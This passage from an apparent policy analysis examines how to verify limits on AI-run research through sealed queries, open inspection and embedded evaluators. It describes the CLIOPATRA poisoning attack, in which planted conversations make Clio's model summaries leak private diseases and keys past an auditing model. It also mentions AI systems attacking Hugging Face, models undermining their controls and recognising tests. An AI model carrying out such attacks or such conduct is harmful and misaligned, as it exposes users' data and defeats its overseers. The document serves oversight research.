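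Hosts would therefore want to avoid queries that name a method. Asking whether every run used an approved method is safer, because a "yes" doesn't reveal which approved methods the lab used. A "no" reveals that the lab used an unapproved method, but not which one.

### Rebuilding a table from totals

Totals seem safer to release than individual records, but enough of them can expose every record. Suppose a lab has four projects, A to D, and wants to hide which ones AI agents run. The inspector may ask how many projects in a group are agent-run, as long as the group contains at least three. It asks about three groups:

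| Group | Agent-run projects |
|---|---|
| A, B, D | 2 |
| A, C, D | 2 |
| B, C, D | 1 |

The three answers add up to 5. This sum counts A, B and C twice each and D three times, so it can be odd only if agents run D. Subtracting D from each answer leaves one agent-run project among A and B, one among A and C, and none among B and C. So agents run A and D, and people run B and C.

Computer scientists call this a reconstruction attack. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that slightly inaccurate answers do not prevent it. They treated a database as a string of n ones and zeros, and each query counts the ones in a chosen group. The attacker looks for a string that fits all the approximate answers. With enough answers, any string that fits must closely resemble the real one. Errors can prevent this only if they are at least on the order of √n,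 or around 100 for 10,000 jobs.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook as saying that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" will inevitably destroy privacy. OpenDP, which develops privacy software, publishes a worked example in which an attacker targets a hidden column recording who is a US citizen.

The attack requires the inspector to choose the groups, which the GPU-hour query doesn't allow because it always covers every job in the quarter. A query for the agents' total GPU-hours would be riskier if the inspector could request separate totals by team, chip type or date. If two totals cover date ranges that differ by one day, subtracting one from the other gives that day's figure. The two sides should agree on the groups in advance and make sure they don't overlap.

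### Refusals, delays and error messages

A host that refuses questions whose answers would reveal too much can still reveal the secret by refusing. Suppose the inspector asks for the size of the largest job in projects A, B and C, and the answer is 90,000 GPU-hours. The inspector then asks about A and B alone. If the answer is again 90,000, the host can give it without revealing C's figure. If the answer is smaller, it would show that the 90,000 GPU-hour job belonged to C, so the host refuses. An inspector who knows the host's rule can then infer C's figure from the refusal.

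Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim analysed this problem in "Simulatable Auditing" (2005). They proposed that the host decide whether to refuse by looking only at the questions and the earlier answers, not at the records. The inspector could then predict every refusal, so the inspector would learn nothing from one. In the example, the host would refuse the second question whatever the records contained. This method also blocks some harmless questions.

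In a sealed inspection, the host checks each answer before releasing it. If the host released every "no" and withheld every "yes", a refusal would reveal that the answer was "yes". The agreement should therefore list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as overlap with an earlier query, and require the host to object before the program runs. Without such a rule, a question with four possible answers effectively has a fifth, refusal, which raises the maximum that 40 questions can reveal from 80 bits to about 93.

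The time an answer takes can also leak information, and Rowstron's prototype does not hide how long the auditor took. The GPU-hour program stops as soon as it finds a clear breach, so if the job table is in date order, a fast "yes" suggests that the breach came early in the quarter. The program has to read every row before it returns "no", so the delay gives a rough idea of how many jobs the lab ran. If an inspector could distinguish 1,000 different delays, timing could add up to ten bits to each answer, or 400 bits over 40 questions.

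Rowstron suggests releasing every answer after the same delay, for example 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which is acceptable for a quarterly inspection. Rowstron also regards irregular internet delays as a natural defence when the auditor uses a remote model. This protection is weaker, because an inspector who can repeat similar questions can average out the irregularities.

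Error messages need the same care. A message such as "unknown chip type in row 48,213" reveals that the lab has an unusual chip and ran at least 48,213 jobs. The program should give the details to the host and only the word "error" to the inspector.

### Minimum group sizes

Organisations that publish statistics often withhold figures about small groups. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this in a study of how people in different occupations use the chatbot. An outside vendor held employment data on about 130,000 users. The researchers could analyse these data only in a "data clean room", a computing system in which neither side could view or export the other's records.

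A committee made up of six of the paper's authors approved each analysis that used the employment data, and the vendor then had to approve the code. The vendor accepted only code whose results covered groups of at least 100 users. If the data had included only 99 anaesthetists, for instance, the results would have omitted their figures or counted them among medical professionals. The vendor deleted the employment data when the study ended.

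The procedure resembles a sealed query because both sides approved the code before it ran. But the researchers wanted to know about large groups of people, whereas an inspector may be looking for one forbidden job, which a minimum group size would hide.

Leaving a small group out of a report can fail to hide it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example involving 100 conversations. If a report lists 70% as showing "low" frustration and 29% as "medium" but leaves out "high", readers can still work out that the one remaining conversation was "high". Anthropic does not consider this a privacy breach unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

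### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise that sets a formal limit on what an answer reveals about any one record. Let D and D′ be two versions of a job table that differ by a single row. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one job can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. ε adds up over repeated queries. Forty queries at 0.1 have a combined ε of 4, which allows a factor of about 55. Differential privacy therefore needs a query budget too.

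The method works well for large totals. A standard version adds noise whose average size is the most that one job can contribute, divided by ε. If no job can use more than 100,000 GPU-hours and ε is 1, the average error is 100,000 GPU-hours. That is about 0.2% of a quarterly total of 41 million GPU-hours, which is roughly what Meta's two research clusters would use.

The noise makes the answer almost useless for detecting a single violation, because it hides whether any one row is in the table. Suppose a test at ε = 1 catches a single forbidden job 95% of the time, so it clears a guilty lab 5% of the time. By the formula, it can clear an otherwise identical innocent lab at most 2.7 times as often, or about 14% of the time, so it would falsely accuse that lab at least 86% of the time. To catch 95% of such violations with only 5% false alarms, ε would have to be at least 2.9. One job could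 then change the probability of an answer by a factor of 19, which is much weaker protection.

Differential privacy also does little for some of a lab's main secrets. Researchers developed it to protect individual people in a dataset, and it adds noise to conceal any one row. That noise doesn't hide a total, such as how much computing a lab's agents use, or a method that the lab uses in every job, and the lab may want to keep either secret.

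### Clio and the attack on it

Anthropic already uses language models to analyse private conversations and report only general patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system with four layers of protection:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
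3. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy, because it is hard to apply to written descriptions. In their own test on 5,000 conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private information. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that would not have been visible in any single conversation. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an inspector could afford to run a similar system on the transcripts of a lab's agents.

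Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could defeat all four layers at once. They built a local copy of Clio and filled it with public conversations and invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease. To do this, the attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the model mention the disease in the group's description.

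The results depended on which models the copy used. With Qwen, a family of open Chinese models, the attack extracted a disease from 65% of the target conversations, and nearly all the answers were correct. With Anthropic's models, it extracted one from 17%, and every answer was correct. The attack became harder in larger collections. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate against Anthropic's models fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000.

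In these tests, the attack produced 163 descriptions that revealed the target's disease, and the final layer, an auditing model, flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy score, partly because they contained no names. In an inspection, a model checking its own side's output for trade secrets might make a similar mistake, since a rival could recognise a method from details that seem harmless on their own.

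Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on 100 artificial coding requests, each containing a 24-character access key, and extracted 56 of the keys. The requests asked for the key to appear unchanged, which probably made the attack easier. But a single random key of this kind carries about 124 bits, more than all the answers in one of Rowstron's sessions, so written descriptions can leak far more than answers limited to four words.

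Adding differential privacy to a similar system made the attack much less reliable. At ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the diseases the attack reported were correct, depending on the model. This ε is much higher than organisations normally use, but the privacy protection still made the descriptions noticeably less useful.

#### Outside researchers and an outside audit

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, use Clio to study their own questions. Anthropic has since renamed Clio Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the grouped results. METR is studying how much time coding agents save, and hopes to learn how much the agents speed up research. An agreement on automated AI research would need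 similar information about a lab's own staff and agents instead of its customers.

Anthropic's staff read every group description before release and edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Anthropic could also withhold its own confidential information. A host in an arms control inspection could abuse a power like this to hide breaches.

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. A description of a lab's logs could expose an internal tool in the same way.

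Annamalai and colleagues think the audit does not rule out their attack. The specialists worked from finished results and did not plant conversations. Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so is too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker would not know the sampling dates in advance and few planted conversations would survive random selection. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers running a study, and their acquaintances, may know its design, and that malicious users already send AI companies very large numbers of messages. Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the attacker is someone curious about one customer, but a government after a rival's research secrets could use far more accounts and make far more attempts.

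That government could open ordinary accounts with the lab's chatbot, so its planted text would enter any customer logs that an inspection program read. Fixed answers would limit the damage, since the text could at most change which permitted answer the program gave. Annamalai and colleagues think that sorting messages into predefined categories, as OpenAI's study did, leaves less room for their kind of attack than written descriptions do. But an attacker could use fake accounts to bring a small group up to the 100-user minimum, then subtract those accounts' known contribution from the result.

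### What the questions reveal about the inspector

The host also learns from the inspection. In Rowstron's prototype, the host's log contains every question, and the sequence shows what the inspector suspects. If the inspector asks about one cluster during one week in March, the host may conclude that an employee has talked and start looking for the informant. The inspector could therefore lose a valuable source by asking a careless question.

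Questions can also reveal research secrets to the host. If an inspector asks whether a lab uses a certain unpublished training method, the lab learns that the method exists and that a rival takes it seriously. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter. A 200-letter question could therefore give the host about 200 bits, which may be more than the inspector gets from a whole session of answers.

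Asking the same standard questions every quarter would reveal little about what the inspector knows, but it would also prevent the inspector from following up a tip. The inspector could instead hide a specific question among similar ones. If a lab has ten clusters, asking about every cluster for each of the quarter's 13 weeks would conceal which cluster and week mattered, but it would take 130 questions, and the limit is 40. Protected hardware could work out all 130 answers and let the inspector privately collect one, as with the library of checks. This would use up only one question.

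## Disputed answers, escalation and the case for open access

Suppose the 10,000 GPU-hour query returns "yes" for the third quarter. An agent may have launched a forbidden training job, or the cause may be a mislabelled account or a mistake in the program. The inspector cannot tell which from a one-word answer. The job's code and the staff's messages about it would probably settle the question, but the host wants to keep both private.

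"Unsure" and "error" are just as ambiguous, because either can come from an ordinary fault or from deliberate interference with the records.

If governments treated every "yes" as a breach, an honest lab with slightly faulty records could fail almost every quarter, and the agreement would not last long. But accepting every excuse would make cheating safe, so governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a disputed answer and how much the host must reveal at each stage.

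### An escalation ladder

No treaty yet has such a procedure for AI records. One possible version has five steps, and the two sides would stop at the first step that settles the dispute.

| Step | What it can settle | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the program on another machine | Whether a hardware fault caused the answer | Almost nothing new |
| 2. Run a second program written from the same rule | Whether a programming mistake caused it | Whether the programs agree |
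| 3. Release the flagged record's fingerprint | Which record is in dispute | The record's place in the log |
| 4. Let a cleared panel read the record | Whether there was a breach, a faulty record or an unclear rule | The panel's finding |
| 5. Open the lab to inspectors | How far the breach went and who knew about it | Whatever the inspectors see |

A fixed script should give the same answer every time it reads the same records, so a different answer on a second machine points to a hardware fault. A language model's answer may change by chance, so the two sides should decide how many times to rerun it and how to combine the results before they see the first result. Otherwise each side would want to stop as soon as it got an answer it liked.

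A second program can expose a mistake in the first, but both will repeat an error in the rule or the log. While these checks run, the host can use its private list of flagged records to look for an explanation. The inspector should accept only explanations that rest on records the host committed before the query ran, such as the agent's transcript from that day, because a host can easily write a convincing memo afterwards.

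The third step points to the disputed record without showing its contents. If the host committed to each job separately, in order, the fingerprint identifies one of perhaps 1,044,000 jobs in the quarter. This gives the inspector about 20 bits of information, including roughly when the job started. The host can then no longer produce a different, harmless job in its defence. The inspector can also ask narrower sealed questions about that one record, or compare its date with the data centre's electricity use.

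If the dispute continues, a few people have to read the record. The panel might have two members from each side and one from a neutral country. They would work at the lab, on the host's computers, without phones or notes, and report only "breach", "faulty record", "faulty program" or "unclear rule". They would still remember what they read, and the experts best able to judge whether a training method is banned could also learn the most from it. However, the host would expose only one job instead of its whole repository.

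Open inspection comes last because it exposes the most private information. Inspectors would read the surrounding records and question staff, under managed access rules like those for chemical plants. If a government had to make an accusation to trigger this step, it might go unused, like challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agreement could instead escalate unresolved cases automatically, for example after 30 days at each step.

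Both sides could abuse the escalation process. An inspector curious about one project could write a vague query likely to return "unsure", then escalate until someone read the project's files. A yearly limit on cases sent to the panel would discourage this, especially if cases in which the panel found a breach did not count toward the limit. A host could stall at every step, so the agreement should treat a missed deadline as a refusal and let other governments decide what to infer from it.

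### Budgets for faults

Computers sometimes fail by accident, but either side could also cause a fault on purpose. In the cross-checked auditing environment, each deliberate disagreement between the machines could leak one bit. If the inspector asks 40 questions and there is no limit on faults, the pattern of faults could leak 40 bits.

A fault budget reduces this. Suppose the agreement tolerates two faults a quarter, and a third stops all queries until both sides have investigated. The number of possible patterns, with zero, one, two or three faults, is:

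1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701

Since log₂(10,701) is about 13.4, the faults could carry at most about 13 bits.

The budget does less to stop a host from hiding a breach. A host that knows which query will reveal the breach needs only one well-timed fault, and any workable budget would allow one. A fault should therefore only delay an answer. The host would keep the committed records while the two sides repaired the system, and the program would then run on them again.

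The right budget depends on how often equipment fails when nobody has tampered with it, which the two sides could measure in trials with made-up records. If 1% of runs fail at random, a quarter with 40 queries has about a 0.75% chance of three or more faults. Over ten years, the chance of this happening in at least one quarter is about 26%. Exceeding the budget should therefore trigger an examination of the equipment, but should not count as a breach in itself.

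An annual limit would catch a host that used its full allowance of faults every quarter. That host would have eight faults in 160 queries over the year. An honest host whose equipment had a 1% failure rate would have that many in fewer than one year in 4,000.

To find the cause of a fault, the two sides could replay the failed run on a spare machine kept under both their seals. If the fault happened again, they would look for a problem in the program or the records. If it didn't, they would suspect the original machine.

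### The case for whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes starting with open inspection, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code repositories, work logs, staff messages and data on chip use. They could also examine data centres and question employees.

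The proposal responds to people who think an agreement must wait for tools that protect secrets. AI Frontiers accepts that those tools are not yet robust against a government. Making them robust could take years of research, while inspectors could start reading logs as soon as the two governments agreed to let them.

Much of the necessary monitoring already exists. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors could start with the largest computing jobs and check whether they involve research into more capable models. They could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work alone and stop agents from launching training runs. AI systems could search the records for possible violations, and people would review the results.

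Open access would remove many of the difficulties of applying the 10,000 GPU-hour rule through a sealed query. An inspector who saw four linked jobs of 7,500 GPU-hours each could read the experiment plan and ask the team whether the jobs were one training run. Nobody would have to define "launch" precisely enough for a program to apply the definition.

The obvious drawback of open access is that each country would see the other's methods. AI Frontiers argues that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten staff, break into networks or hide spyware in hardware. If one country tried to race ahead, its rival would therefore soon catch up by stealing its methods.

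Open access to declared labs would not reveal secret ones. AI Frontiers proposes finding these by having the leading chip producers hand over detailed records of production and sales. Inspectors would compare the records with the chips in declared projects, and also check satellite images and electricity data. These checks should be better at detecting large data centres than the clusters of eight chips on which researchers have developed many important methods.

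AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's military bases. This precedent shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at very sensitive sites. But counting warheads does not reveal how to build them. Letting an inspector read a lab's training code is more like handing over a warhead's design, which neither country did.

#### A more open proposal

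The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, goes further in its *Plan A*. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan's central mechanism as "total research transparency" between the United States and China. To a first approximation, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. Countries would examine the research first and then negotiate about what to ban.

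Sealed queries can test only for things the negotiators thought of in advance. Open access would avoid this weakness, but it would give up the secrecy that sealed queries are meant to protect.

### Objections from hosts, and the risk of theft

Leaks differ in how much they reveal, which the argument that secrets leak anyway doesn't account for. A spy may get part of a method, months late, without knowing whether it worked. An inspector with access to the whole lab would see current code, failed experiments and results, and could ask the researchers to explain them. The inspector's government would also keep this knowledge if the agreement collapsed.

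How much this matters depends on how well labs could protect their secrets. If a determined government can already steal what it wants, sealed software protects secrets that the host has effectively lost, and opening the whole lab to inspectors would reveal little more. If labs could greatly improve their security within a few years, opening them would give away secrets they might have kept. The country with the better methods would have more to lose from open inspection.

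Labs are reluctant to share such information even within their own countries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show this material to evaluators it trusts and let them publish their conclusions. This arrangement would not satisfy a lab whose inspector worked for a rival government.

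Even honest inspectors give attackers more places to steal from. In 2026, attackers stole a key from the evaluation group METR that gave access to public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Keeping inspectors' work on computers inside the lab would reduce this risk.

### What labs had conceded by December 2026

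AI companies have started letting outsiders see much more than they did a year ago. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out its earlier terms. Outside evaluators mainly tested models or reviewed OpenAI's methods. They needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential under their contracts.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. By then, the model may already have caused harm inside the company. The danger also depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

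After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic made a similar commitment. These arrangements are called embedded assessments because the evaluators work inside the company.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a METR team in October. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential evidence from what they publish.

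The first results come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development, the same subject that a restriction on automated research concerns. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the findings, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

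Readers were therefore in much the same position as an inspector who receives only a verdict. They had the conclusion and a description of what was missing, and had to trust METR's judgement about the rest.

Full access did not make the conclusion simple either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A sealed program given the same question should probably return "unsure", since even people who could read private documents and question the company remained uncertain.

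Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

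#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, gives the most detailed terms. The lab will spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

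Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Under the agreement, a dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted report. This process resembles the cleared panel, except that everyone who hears the dispute belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

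Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An agreement on automated research would need to cover those models in particular, since a lab could use its best system for months of research before releasing it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Under the rules quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the evaluators may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say so. An arms control agreement could use the same rules, because they let a host protect a secret but make the refusal visible.

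METR's work at OpenAI will focus on misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR can choose its priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring systems, which METR proposed in October. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

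Critics think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give a worried employee good reason to stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

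Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for evaluators also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but in an inspection for banned research it could give a host time to remove evidence, unless the host had already committed its records.

#### GovAI's recommendations and the White House accord

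*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, considers seven questions that anyone setting up such an arrangement has to answer: the assessment's scope, how evaluators gather information, how long they stay, when they start, the terms of engagement, what they disclose and how they escalate problems. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These should cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models behave as intended. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are not yet continuous.

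The American government has also obtained a promise of outside audits. Under a September accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX made four general safety commitments. In December they added dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

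The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish and give foreign governments no access. The concessions of 2026 show that labs will let outsiders read some of their secrets when the labs can approve the readers, limit what those readers see and redact what they publish. A rival government's inspector could not accept all of those conditions.

### What each approach can detect

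Open and sealed access are good at finding different things. This comparison assumes the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposes, which involves more access than any evaluator at OpenAI has.

| What happens at the lab | Sealed queries | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| An agent launches a large job, and the log records it | A short program finds it | Inspectors find it if they search the log with software |
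| Staff alter a log after committing to it | The fingerprints no longer match | Inspectors may miss the change unless they also hold fingerprints |
| A researcher approves agents' jobs without reading them | The log shows human approval | Interviews or messages may expose the habit |
| A team disguises a banned method in its code | An AI reviewer may miss it | An expert can question the team and ask for its notes |
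| A team runs experiments at a secret site | The program has no records to read | A message, a purchase or an absent colleague may give it away |

The case for open access is strongest where the evidence is about people's intentions. Open access also lets inspectors notice problems that nobody has written a rule about. But inspectors with open access would still need commitments to detect altered logs, and software to work through a million jobs a quarter.

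The lack of settled measures is a problem for both. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. The objection applies strongly to any rule about how dangerous a model is or how much it speeds up research, but is weaker for a limit on GPU-hours, which inspectors can define and count.

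### Combining sealed and open access

Adding a few random open inspections to a sealed system would help less than it might seem. Suppose sealed queries have a 50% chance of finding a violation in one of a lab's projects. Inspectors also read one project in 20, chosen at random, and would recognise the violation 90% of the time if they chose the right project. The combined chance of finding it is:

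0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 52%

Inspectors' time is better spent on the projects that sealed queries flag, where they can separate real breaches from false alarms. Random visits would still be useful, because inspectors could compare a few projects with their records to estimate how often the logs are wrong, and therefore how much to trust the sealed answers about other projects.

The two sides could also divide the records by how much they reveal. Inspectors might read job logs and the rules for what agents may launch directly, while examining training code only through sealed queries. Staff messages would be harder to classify, because one conversation can contain both evidence of a breach and an explanation of a new method.

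Embedded evaluators could help prepare for sealed inspections. A group like METR, working inside a lab in its own country, could learn which records the lab keeps, how often accounts are mislabelled and which questions have clear answers. It could then help write and test the queries that a foreign inspector would use. The foreign inspector would still need its own evidence that the answers were true, since a government can put pressure on evaluators in its own country.

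Governments in a hurry might reverse the order, starting with whole-lab inspection and moving to sealed software later. AI Frontiers expects open inspection could last for many years while the two countries developed more sophisticated tools. The switch would protect only new research, because the inspectors would already have seen everything the labs had done before then.
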